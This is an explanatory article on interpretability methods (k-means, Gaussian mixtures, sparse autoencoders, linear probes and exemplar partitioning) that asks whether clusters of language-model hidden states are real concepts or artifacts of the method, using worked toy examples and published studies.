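# Are unsupervised activation clusters real concepts or artifacts of the method?

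## Four ways to describe hidden states

Activation clustering sorts a language model's internal vectors into groups without using labels. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and these vectors are the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text it processes. When an algorithm groups the vectors by similarity, the members of a group often share something a person can name, such as coming from legal prose or being days of the week. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, would like to treat such groups as concepts the model has formed. But a clustering algorithm returns groups even for data that have no natural groups, so a tidy group may come from the model, from the algorithm and its settings, or partly from each.

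K-means and Gaussian mixtures sort hidden-state vectors into groups. Sparse autoencoders express each vector as a sum of a few directions, so one vector can carry several concepts at once. Linear probes detect a concept that a person picked in advance, which makes them a useful standard for judging the other methods.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Every token therefore has one vector per layer, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains. That vector is a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and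 hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a passage of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states.

Researchers usually collect hidden states from one layer, over a large body of text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because a layer near the end should hold many features without yet specializing in predicting the next word. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used layers about one third and two thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and fitted each of their own models to 100 million hidden states.

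A space with 4,096 dimensions is impossible to draw, but seven invented points in two dimensions are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose the horizontal coordinate increases with how French a text is and the vertical coordinate with how legal its language is. Three tokens from French recipes are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Three tokens from English contracts are at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). One token from a French contract is at (2, 2). The example assumes that the two properties are separate and add up, which is contested for real models. Real coordinates also rarely have such simple meanings.

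Researchers sometimes rescale hidden states before clustering them. Gao and colleagues, for instance, scaled each one to length 1. Doing the same here would put all three recipe tokens on (1, 0), all three English contract tokens on (0, 1), and the French contract token at about (0.71, 0.71). This would remove differences in strength and give an algorithm that groups by distance quite different data. The examples below use the unscaled points.

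### K-means

K-means takes a number of clusters K and looks for K centroids such that the points lie close to their nearest one. Write $x_n$ for the n-th point, $\mu_k$ for the k-th centroid, and $r_{nk}$ for an indicator that equals 1 if point n belongs to cluster k and 0 otherwise. The algorithm tries to make this sum small:

$$J=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{nk}\,\lVert x_n-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

To do so, it starts from some initial centroids, assigns every point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes. *Mixture Models and EM*, a chapter of Christopher Bishop's 2006 machine-learning textbook, explains that the loop must stop because neither step can raise J. It also warns that the loop may stop at a local minimum, a solution that neither step can improve even though a better one exists.

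In this example, K = 2 and the centroids for the seven points start at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The French contract token is at squared distance 4 from the first centroid and 5 from the second, so it is grouped with the recipes. J is 11 after this assignment. Averaging moves the centroids to (2, 0.5) and (0, 2), which lowers J to 7. The next round changes nothing, so the loop ends.

If the centroids start at (1, 0) and (0, 2) instead, the French contract token is closer to (0, 2) and joins the English contracts. The centroids end at (2, 0) and (0.5, 2), and J is again 7. No split of these points into two groups scores below 7, so both answers minimize J, and only the starting centroids determine whether the French contract is grouped as French or as legal.

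The choice of K matters just as much. With K = 3, the French contract token can have its own cluster, and J drops to 4. With K = 7, every point is its own centroid, and J is 0.

K-means is good at compression, which helps explain some of this. The textbook chapter applies it to the colours of a photograph with 43,200 pixels by storing ten centroid colours and recording for each pixel only which of the ten is nearest. The result takes 16.7% of the original bits and still resembles the picture, but it doesn't show that the scene contained exactly ten kinds of colour. A set of centroids can efficiently summarise data that vary smoothly, and this holds for hidden states too.

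### Gaussian mixtures

K-means puts each point wholly in one cluster, even a point halfway between two centroids. A Gaussian mixture replaces the hard assignment with probabilities. It models the data as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of cloud k, with all the weights adding up to 1, and $\mu_k$ is its centre. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ gives its width and tilt. For any point, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it came from cloud k, which statisticians call the responsibility of that component:

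$$\gamma_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}$$

The usual way to fit the model is expectation-maximization, or EM, a loop much like the one in k-means. The expectation step computes all the responsibilities from the current clouds. The maximization step refits the clouds, with each point counting in proportion to its responsibility. If $N_k$ is the sum of component k's responsibilities over all N points, the updates are

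$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_n\gamma_k(x_n)\,x_n,\qquad \Sigma_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_n\gamma_k(x_n)(x_n-\mu_k)(x_n-\mu_k)^{\top},\qquad \pi_k=\frac{N_k}{N}$$

Each round of EM raises the likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the data, or leaves it unchanged. EM can also end at a local maximum, and it is slow. On the Old Faithful geyser data set, k-means with two clusters settled after three rounds, while EM from the same starting centres was only close to settled after twenty. People therefore often run k-means first and start the mixture from its centroids. Shafran and colleagues did this with hidden states, but they then fitted the mixture by gradient descent instead of EM. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters in small steps.

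Permuting the labels of the K clouds doesn't change the density, so every solution has K! equivalent versions. "Cluster 17" in one run therefore has no connection to "cluster 17" in another, and anyone comparing two runs has to match the clusters first.

The choice of covariance matrix also affects memberships. A full matrix allows an ellipse at any tilt, a diagonal matrix allows only ellipses that line up with the axes, and a spherical matrix allows only round clouds. Suppose the French cloud is centered at (2, 0) and the legal cloud at (0, 2), with equal weight. If both are round with variance 1, the recipe token at (1, 0) belongs to the French cloud with probability 0.88. If the French cloud instead has variance 0.25 vertically and the legal cloud has variance 0.25 horizontally, with variance 1 in the other direction, the probability rises to 0.97.

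With 4,096 dimensions, a full, symmetric covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, so a thousand components would need more numbers than Llama-3.1-8B has parameters. This is one reason to use a mixture of factor analyzers, a Gaussian mixture in which each component varies mainly along a few learned directions.

Flexible clouds can also collapse. The three recipe tokens lie exactly on a line, so a cloud with a full covariance can shrink its vertical width towards zero around them. The density at those points then grows without limit, as does the likelihood, provided the other cloud covers the remaining points. The textbook chapter describes the same failure for a cloud that shrinks onto a single data point, and suggests watching for collapsing components and resetting them. Collapse is a common risk in a space of thousands of dimensions, because a cluster's full covariance is flat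 in some direction whenever the cluster has no more points than the space has dimensions. The likelihood then has no useful maximum, and the result depends on which safeguard the researcher adds.

K-means is a limiting case of this model. Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, give the argument briefly. Let all the clouds be round with the same fixed variance ε. For two components i and j, the ratio of their responsibilities is

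$$\frac{\gamma_j(x)}{\gamma_i(x)}=\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

If $\mu_i$ is the nearer centre, the exponent goes to minus infinity as ε shrinks to zero, so the nearer component's responsibility goes to 1 for any nonzero weights. The weighted mean in the maximization step then becomes the ordinary mean of the points nearest each centre, which makes the algorithm k-means.

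The French contract token shows how quickly this happens. Its squared distances from (2, 0.5) and (0, 2), the centroids of the first k-means run, are 2.25 and 4. With equal weights, the recipe component has a responsibility of 0.71 at ε = 1, 0.97 at ε = 0.25 and more than 0.999 at ε = 0.1. K-means can also be derived without shrinking the variance. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) cites work by Lücke and Forster, who obtained k-means exactly from a truncated form of EM.

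K-means behaves like a mixture whose clouds are all round and the same size. A long, thin group, such as French tokens with strengths from 1 to 30, fits that model badly, and cutting it into segments can give a lower total squared distance from points to their cluster centers than keeping it whole. The segments would then look like several concepts, perhaps "slightly French" and "very French".

Kulis and Jordan also used the limit to derive DP-means, an algorithm that does not fix K. A point starts a new cluster if its squared distance from every existing centroid exceeds a threshold λ, and the objective becomes J + λK. On the seven points, the objective is 7 + 2λ with two clusters and 4 + 3λ with three, so three clusters are better than two only when λ is below 3. The objective is lowest with three clusters at λ = 2.5 and with two at λ = 5. A researcher who uses DP-means has to choose λ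 instead of K, and the result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the points. Exemplar partitioning, a recent clustering method for hidden states, also relies on a distance threshold.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and describes each hidden state with a handful of them. The latents usually outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition that a whole data set may span very many concepts, while a single text usually contains few of them. The method fits well with superposition, the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

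The network has two parts. An encoder turns a hidden state x into a list z of latent strengths, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. In the version that Gao and colleagues used,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes a score for every latent, and the TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the autoencoder as selecting k vectors out of n and adding them up with weights. This k, the number of active latents per token, is easy to confuse with the capital K of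 k-means, which is the number of clusters.

An older design sets negative scores to zero and, instead of using TopK, adds a penalty $\alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the loss, where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes small strengths to zero but also shrinks large ones. With α = 1 and a dictionary containing the direction (1, 0), the strength that minimizes the loss for the recipe token at (3, 0) is 2.5, although the true strength is 3. Gao and colleagues adopted TopK partly to remove this bias and partly to set the number of active latents directly.

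On the seven points, give the autoencoder two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no offset. With k = 2, the recipe tokens have strengths 1, 2 and 3 on the French latent. The French contract token has strength 2 on both latents, and the reconstruction is perfect. The token that k-means had to place in one group or the other now simply has both properties. (Two latents in two dimensions are too easy a case, of course. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the hidden states of GPT-4.)

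A large dictionary can contain entries that describe nothing. When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some of their autoencoders stopped activating entirely. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by using a suitable initialization and an extra loss term.

For all their differences, k-means and sparse autoencoders belong to one family. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, describe clustering as an extreme case of sparse representation. Dictionary learning looks for a matrix D of directions and a sparse code $z_n$ for each point that minimize

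$$\sum_n\lVert x_n-Dz_n\rVert^2$$

Suppose that each code may have only one non-zero entry, and that this entry must equal 1. Then $Dz_n$ is just one column of D. The best code picks the column nearest to $x_n$, and the best column is the mean of the points that use it. These are the two steps of k-means, and the sum is J. If the single entry may take any strength, the method becomes what engineers call gain-shape vector quantization. Allowing several entries gives general sparse coding. Here is what each step buys on the seven points, always with two dictionary vectors:

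| Code allowed for each point | Method | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, strength fixed at 1 | K-means with K = 2 | 7 |
| One entry, any strength | Gain-shape vector quantization | about 2.9 |
| Two entries, any strength | Sparse coding with k = 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, a one-entry code with the clean directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves an error of 4, all from the French contract token. The best one-entry dictionary has a lower total error because it tilts one direction. For example, it can turn the French direction about 15 degrees towards the legal one, which fits the contract token better and the recipes slightly worse. So the sparsity setting affects which directions a method finds as well as how many it uses, and a dictionary can mix two concepts just because its code has too few entries. Sparse autoencoders also depend on their settings.

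The encoders are also alike. The squared distance from $x$ to a centroid $\mu_k$ expands to $\lVert x\rVert^2-2\mu_k\cdot x+\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$, and the first term is the same for every centroid. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the highest score $\mu_k\cdot x-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. K-means amounts to a linear encoder with a constant added to each score, a TopK rule that keeps only the highest score, and a final step that replaces that score with 1.

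*SplInterp* (2025) describes the same relationship geometrically. K-means divides the space into regions and gives each region one constant output. A sparse autoencoder also divides the space into regions, one for each set of active latents, but within a region the output varies with the input. Because latents combine, the number of possible regions grows quickly. For example, 1,000 latents allow 499,500 pairs. The paper also finds that sparse autoencoders are less accurate than the most general scheme of this type, which combines k-means-like regions with a separate set of local directions in each. In exchange, sparse autoencoders can use a single dictionary for every region.

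Low reconstruction error does not show which description is right. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, but it would reveal no structure. Similarly, K-means with K = 7 can reach zero error on the seven points by giving each point its own cluster, which reveals nothing about how the points are grouped.

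### Linear probes

None of the three methods so far uses labels. A group or a latent comes out of them without a name, and somebody has to inspect examples and propose one. A linear probe works in the opposite order. A person first chooses a concept and marks each text as having it (y = 1) or lacking it (y = 0). The probe then learns a direction w and an offset b, and estimates the probability of the concept as $p_n=\sigma(w\cdot x_n+b)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the logistic loss:

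$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big]$$

The loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct label, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. If we label the recipe tokens and the French contract token as French and the other three as not French, a probe with w = (4, 0) and b = −2 classifies all seven correctly, with a loss of about 0.07. Doubling w and b cuts the loss to about 0.01, and scaling them up further would cut it more. When a line separates the classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum, so in practice researchers add a penalty on the size of w.

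Somebody else might label the same points as legal or not legal. A probe with w = (0, 4) separates those two groups equally well, and the French contract token is a positive example for both probes. A third person might label tokens by whether their coordinates have a high total, which picks out those at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2). A line also separates these three from the other four, although they lie far apart and both of the k-means solutions above split them up. In each case a person chooses the labels, and the hidden states stay the same.

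A successful probe shows that a linear boundary in the space matches a chosen label, which is some evidence that the information is present, but not that the label is a category in the model's own organization. Success on the training examples shows even less in high dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, including random labels, so only accuracy on new examples counts as evidence.

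The same issue arises when researchers use probes to grade unsupervised methods. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, and fitted a logistic probe to each latent to see whether any single one could solve the task. They acknowledge that the measure rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A latent that matches no task on the list scores badly whether it is meaningless or represents something unexpected. Peng and colleagues make a related distinction between using a method to act on concepts the researcher supplies and using it to discover unknown ones.

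### Four meanings of "real"

People who call a cluster real may be making any of four claims, and arguments about clusters often shift from one claim to another.

One claim is that hidden states gather in dense patches with emptier space between them. A second is that the groups recur, so that a new seed, a fresh sample of text or a different algorithm gives much the same result. A third is that someone who reads a group's members can state what they share and correctly judge whether a new text belongs. The last claim is that the model uses the group. Researchers test this by changing a hidden state while the model is running, for instance by moving it towards a centroid, and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the concept.

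K-means can find the same groups on repeated runs when the data contain no clumps, and different groups when they do. If points are spread evenly along a long strip, k-means with K = 2 will cut the strip near the middle in almost every run, so the groups recur without any clumps. If the points instead form three tight, distinct clumps at the corners of an equilateral triangle, k-means with K = 2 must merge two of them, and which two depends on the starting centroids.

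A cluster can also be recognizable to readers without being used by the model. Any reader would recognize a cluster of tokens that follow a comma, but later layers may not use that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. Conversely, moving hidden states towards some centroid might reliably change the model's predictions even if nobody can say what the cluster's members share. A reader would label the recipe cluster from the first k-means run "French", and all four of its tokens are French, but a different starting position removes one of them.

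## The case that clusters are regions the model has formed

Researchers who think clusters reflect real concepts start from the task language models learn, which is predicting the next word. A model benefits from treating two contexts alike when the same words can follow them. For example, "The vet examined the" and "Our neighbours have adopted a" differ in wording, but "dog" and "cat" are likely after both. If training moves the activations for such contexts close together, the resulting regions are categories the model has formed, and a clustering algorithm only has to find them.

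### Why prediction should group contexts

At the last layer, part of this argument is exact. Let $h$ be the hidden state from which the model makes its prediction, after any final rescaling, and let $a_v$ be the output vector for word v. The model gives each word the score $a_v\cdot h$, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. For any two words v and w,

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(w)}=(a_v-a_w)\cdot h$$

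If two contexts with final hidden states $h$ and $h'$ lead to identical predictions, then $(a_v-a_w)\cdot(h-h')=0$ for every pair of words $v$ and $w$. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so the differences between output vectors should span the space, in which case $h$ and $h'$ must be equal. If the predictions are only similar, the hidden states can still be far apart in a direction that barely affects any score.

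The equation holds for any set of weights, so it doesn't show which groups training produces. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in a simplified setting where each context's vector can take any value. They found that the vectors for contexts with the same set of possible next words collapse together in a suitable subspace, and they checked this on synthetic data and small samples of real text.

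Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, took this further and worked out which groups should form. They start with a table S that has a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 wherever the word follows the context in the training data and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting each column's mean gives a centred table, which they factor by singular value decomposition:

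$$\tilde S=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each factor pairs a pattern over words (a column of U) with a pattern over contexts (a column of V), and its singular value in Σ measures how much of the table it accounts for. After long training in the simplified setting, the directions of the word and context vectors closely follow these factors.

Take, for example, a table showing which of the words dog, cat, rose and tulip are allowed in each of six contexts. One context allows dog or cat, one allows only dog and one only cat, and the other three do the same for rose and tulip. The largest singular value is √3, and its factor has one sign for the animal contexts and the opposite sign for the plant contexts. Two smaller factors, each with singular value 1, separate dog from cat and rose from tulip. The table therefore contains two broad categories with finer ones inside them, even though it has no category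 labels.

Broad categories should also form earlier. If the loss is squared error, the time a factor takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the split between animals and plants would take about 58% as long as the finer splits. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw this order in a two-layer transformer that learned sentences about organisms. It had formed "animals" and "plants" by the 20th pass through the data, while categories such as "lives in water" formed between the 40th and the 200th.

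In simplified samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, combinations of signs across the top five to seven factors picked out past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers, while single factors had no clear meaning. K-means on the top factors recovered some of the same groups. Each category therefore corresponded to a corner of the space rather than a single direction, which fits the case for regions. Contexts with phrases like "want to" also had the same signs as the infinitives that follow them, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis conclude that contexts "acquire meaning partly from what they predict".

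The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has about 31 times as many tokens as dimensions. It also lets each context's vector vary freely, although a real model computes all of them with the same weights. And it describes the last layer, while much clustering work uses earlier ones. More importantly for clusters, the theory explains why hidden states with similar predictions should be close, but not why there should be empty space between groups. If likely continuations change gradually across contexts, the hidden states can too, and the algorithm would then determine where one cluster ends and the next begins.

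### From Elman's network to BERT

The first evidence for such groups is much older than today's language models. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary had an input code with a single 1 in its own position, so the codes contained no information about word class or similarity between words.

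After training, Elman froze the network, ran the text through it once more and averaged the hidden states of each word over all its contexts. Hierarchical clustering then grouped the 29 averages into a tree, joining the most similar ones first. Verbs formed one large branch and nouns another. Among the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and breakable objects from food. Elman described the tree spatially, with nearby hidden states forming classes and broader categories taking up larger regions.

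Tony Plate objected that the averaging might have created the tree. A word's hidden state depends heavily on the words before it, and nouns of the same class tend to follow the same words. Their average hidden states could therefore be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual hidden states. Every occurrence of a word fell in that word's branch, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same. This removes the averaging, but clustering the hidden states of an untrained network would be a more direct check, because they also depend on the preceding words.

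In another test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and allowed no further learning. Zog took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had never learned anything about zog's code, so the word's position must have come from the words before it. This result fits the idea that contexts determine regions, though this tree also used averages and Plate's objection applies to it.

Artificial grammars allow a stricter comparison because the researcher knows which states a good predictor must distinguish. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's type of network on strings from such a grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden states encoded information relevant to predicting the next symbol, drawn from the path so far.

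Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied hierarchical clustering to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in masked words, so the argument from prediction applies to it with a small change. Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 news sentences and dropped grammatical words, words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. They grouped the tokens' hidden states with Ward's method, which starts with every token as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, which they chose by hand after two standard methods for finding the number of clusters gave unreliable results.

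Three annotators then read 279 of the final-layer clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) to be meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tree above the clusters also made sense, since 142 of 187 clusters still formed a meaningful group when merged with their nearest sibling. For example, one cluster held decimals used as percentages in the news stories, and its sibling held decimals used for amounts of money. Other clusters separated land animals, sea animals and flying animals.

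Ready-made labels would miss many of these distinctions. A part-of-speech tagger, for instance, gives percentages and amounts of money the same tag. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a single part-of-speech tag on at least 90% of their tokens, and merging the tags into nine coarse ones raised the share to 50%. Dalvi and colleagues think the main reason to cluster is that the groups follow the model's distinctions instead of the researcher's.

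However, their definition of a concept was generous enough to include any shared property of form, grammar or meaning, even a common suffix. The annotators also judged only BERT's clusters, so the 87.1% can't be compared with a rate for words grouped in another way.

A follow-up makes a better case that the clusters depend on the model. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues clustered the same text before and after training BERT further on a specific task. When that task was part-of-speech tagging, close to 84% of the clusters in the upper layers matched part-of-speech tags, compared with at most 23% in the original BERT. When the task was judging whether a film review is positive or negative, matches in the final layers fell below 5%, and many clusters instead contained words from only positive or only negative sentences.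 The text, the algorithm and K stayed the same, so the change came from the model. The result doesn't show that the model has 600 groups, the number Durrani and colleagues chose, or that the borders between groups are where Ward's method put them.

### Regions with their own directions

Ward's method and k-means say nothing about how hidden states vary inside a cluster. Shafran and colleagues wanted regions that do, because earlier work suggested that hidden states gather by meaning and that those in one neighbourhood differ along only a few directions. Their mixture of factor analyzers treats each hidden state as if it came about in two steps. The first step picks a region k with probability $\pi_k$. The second produces the hidden state as

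$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Psi)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and z holds one coordinate for each direction. The noise ε is independent in every dimension, so Ψ is diagonal. Since z has variance 1 in each coordinate and is independent of the noise, the covariance of region k is

$$C_k=W_kW_k^{\top}+\Psi$$

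The first term lets a region be long and tilted, and the second gives it some thickness in every direction. All regions share the same Ψ, which keeps a region from collapsing onto a few points. In Llama-3.1-8B, a region's centroid and ten local directions take only 45,056 numbers.

Shafran and colleagues chose the starting centroids by running k-means on a random sample of 4 million hidden states. They gave all regions equal weight and random local directions, set Ψ to the identity matrix, and then used gradient descent to adjust everything together. Using random vectors as the starting centroids instead gave a poorer fit and left the final centroids closer together. Using randomly chosen hidden states was faster than k-means but also gave a poorer fit.

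Once the model is fitted, it can split any hidden state into a region and an offset. The responsibilities show which region explains the hidden state best. Its coordinates within that region are then

$$\hat z_k=\big(I+W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}W_k\big)^{-1}W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

If one region has nearly all the responsibility, x is approximately $\mu_k+W_k\hat z_k$. Otherwise the reconstruction is an average over regions, weighted by responsibility.

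In an example with the recipe and contract tokens, the French region has the centroid (2, 0), a single local direction (1, 0) and a noise variance of 0.25 in both dimensions. The recipe token at (3, 0) then gets the coordinate 0.8. Its region part is (2, 0), its offset is (0.8, 0), and the formula attributes the remaining 0.2 to noise. A second, legal region has the centroid (0, 2), the direction (0, 1) and equal weight. The French contract token at (2, 2) fits both regions equally badly and has coordinate 0 in each, so its reconstruction is (1, 1), which is not close to the token. A third region at (2, 2) would fix this. This kind of mixture handles common combinations of properties by giving each combination its own region, whereas a sparse autoencoder adds up latents.

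Rotating the local directions (the columns of $W_k$) among themselves leaves $C_k$ unchanged, so the data can't determine the individual directions. Only the subspace they span is well defined, and Shafran and colleagues interpret that subspace.

They trained 12 of these mixtures, using two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. To see what a region contained, they read the contexts with the highest likelihood under it. Some regions were narrow, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that held the word "National" in different contexts. Moving hidden states towards its centroid promoted words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". Its local directions promoted more specific sets, one with "League", "Football" and "Hockey" and another with "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". These words all tend to follow "National", which fits the argument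 from prediction.

Other regions were broad. One covered film genres, and its centroid promoted "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One local direction led towards fantasy and role-playing games, another towards television series and a third towards detective and spy stories.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions as narrow or broad. Most regions in Llama-3.1-8B were broad, even when there were 32,000 regions, while those in Gemma-2-2B tended to be narrow and to follow particular tokens. The training text and fitting procedure were the same for both models, so this difference is further evidence that clusters depend on the model. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may be part of the reason.

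Many concepts took up more than one region. For example, one region held expressions of happiness, a nearby one held surprise, and together with their neighbours they covered emotions in general. To measure how common this was, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with about 8,000 components and found the three nearest centroids to each. GPT-5-mini read sample contexts and counted how many of the three neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two did for 36%, and all three did for 20%. On average, 1.17 of the three neighbours shared the theme, or about 39%. They don't report the rate for randomly paired regions, but it is probably much lower, since there are thousands of regions on very different subjects.

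Shafran and colleagues conclude that a concept may be a group of neighbouring regions. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that each cluster is a category of the model. The neighbour test can't distinguish separate clumps that happen to be close from segments of one continuous group.

### Observed hidden states as centres

K-means and the mixture require K in advance and describe each region by an average. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoids both. Exemplar partitioning first takes a calibration sample of hidden states and estimates their common centre c. It then replaces every hidden state x by its direction from that centre,

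$$\phi(x)=\frac{x-c}{\lVert x-c\rVert}$$

and defines the distance between two hidden states as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their directions. The centring matters because hidden states share a large common component that would make them all look similar.

The user chooses a percentile p, and the algorithm sets its threshold so that about p% of the pairwise distances in the calibration sample fall below it. It then processes the remaining hidden states as a stream. Each one joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the distance is within the threshold, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a whole batch (16,384 hidden states in the main runs) adds no exemplar. With p = 2 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it stopped after about 5 million hidden states and produced 5,129 regions.

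Rumbelow keeps exemplars fixed for two reasons. An average of hidden states may be a point the model never produces, so it is hard to say what it stands for. The k-means centroid at (2, 0.5) in the recipe example isn't the position of any token. An average also shifts as its region grows, which changes which hidden states join the region next. In Rumbelow's trials with moving averages, some regions drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the stream. The method still stores each region's average as a summary but doesn't use it to build the regions.

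Because each exemplar is a real hidden state, it also comes with the text that produced it. A researcher can run the same text through another model, or look at another layer, and see which region it falls into there.

Rumbelow used this to compare models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. As in the work on BERT, the clusters changed when the model did. The data were 1,176 harmful prompts and 1,176 harmless ones. In the original Gemma-2-2B, no layer had more than 23% of the harmful prompts in regions that contained only harmful prompts. In the tuned version, the best layer had 99%. Part of the rise comes from the larger number of regions after tuning, but a clear gap remains when the number of regions is similar, with 23% at 49 regions before tuning and 54% at 57 regions after it. K-means on the words of the prompts, with 161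 clusters, reached only 27%, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result.

The regions still depend on the algorithm, specifically on the threshold and the order of the stream, as with DP-means. For example, with the uncentred directions of the seven recipe and contract tokens and a threshold of 0.4, the order changes the number of regions. If a recipe token comes first and an English contract token second, they are at distance 1, so each starts a region, and the French contract token later joins one of the two. If the French contract token comes first, all the others are within 0.29 of it, so they form a single region.

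Rumbelow also describes a limit on which concepts can get a region. Hidden states are close when they share their strongest features, so coarse regions group them by those features. In a test with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", the last token's hidden states formed three regions at a coarse setting, one for each final colour, and six at a finer setting, one for each ordered pair of colours. No setting produced a region for blue in brackets regardless of the final colour. A concept that is always in the background is therefore hard to capture with regions, whereas a sparse autoencoder could in principle give the bracketed colour its own latent.

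### What this view predicts

If hidden states gather in regions, a mixture of several components should fit new hidden states better than a single component, and this advantage should shrink on artificial data with the same mean and covariance but no groups. Adding regions should also eventually stop improving the fit, or the finer regions should at least fit inside the coarser ones. Dalvi et al. and Durrani et al. both looked for a best number of clusters and found no reliable one, which is mild early evidence against the simplest version of the view.

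If the model formed these regions, clustering runs with different random seeds or text order should find mostly the same ones. The borders might shift somewhat, and neighbouring regions, which often share a theme, might divide it differently from run to run. But if whole themes appeared in one run and vanished in the next, it would be hard to argue that they belong to the model.

For most regions, people should be able to recognise what the members have in common, and they should do so more often than for comparison groups. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may rely on relations between words that people can't understand, so a few unreadable clusters don't count against the view. If most clusters were unreadable, this defence would make the view very hard to test.

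Regions should match supervised probes best on concepts that make up a large part of the hidden state, and less well on weak background properties like the bracketed colour. A region can be narrower than a label, as with percentages and amounts of money, so a fair comparison would let several regions together represent one concept.

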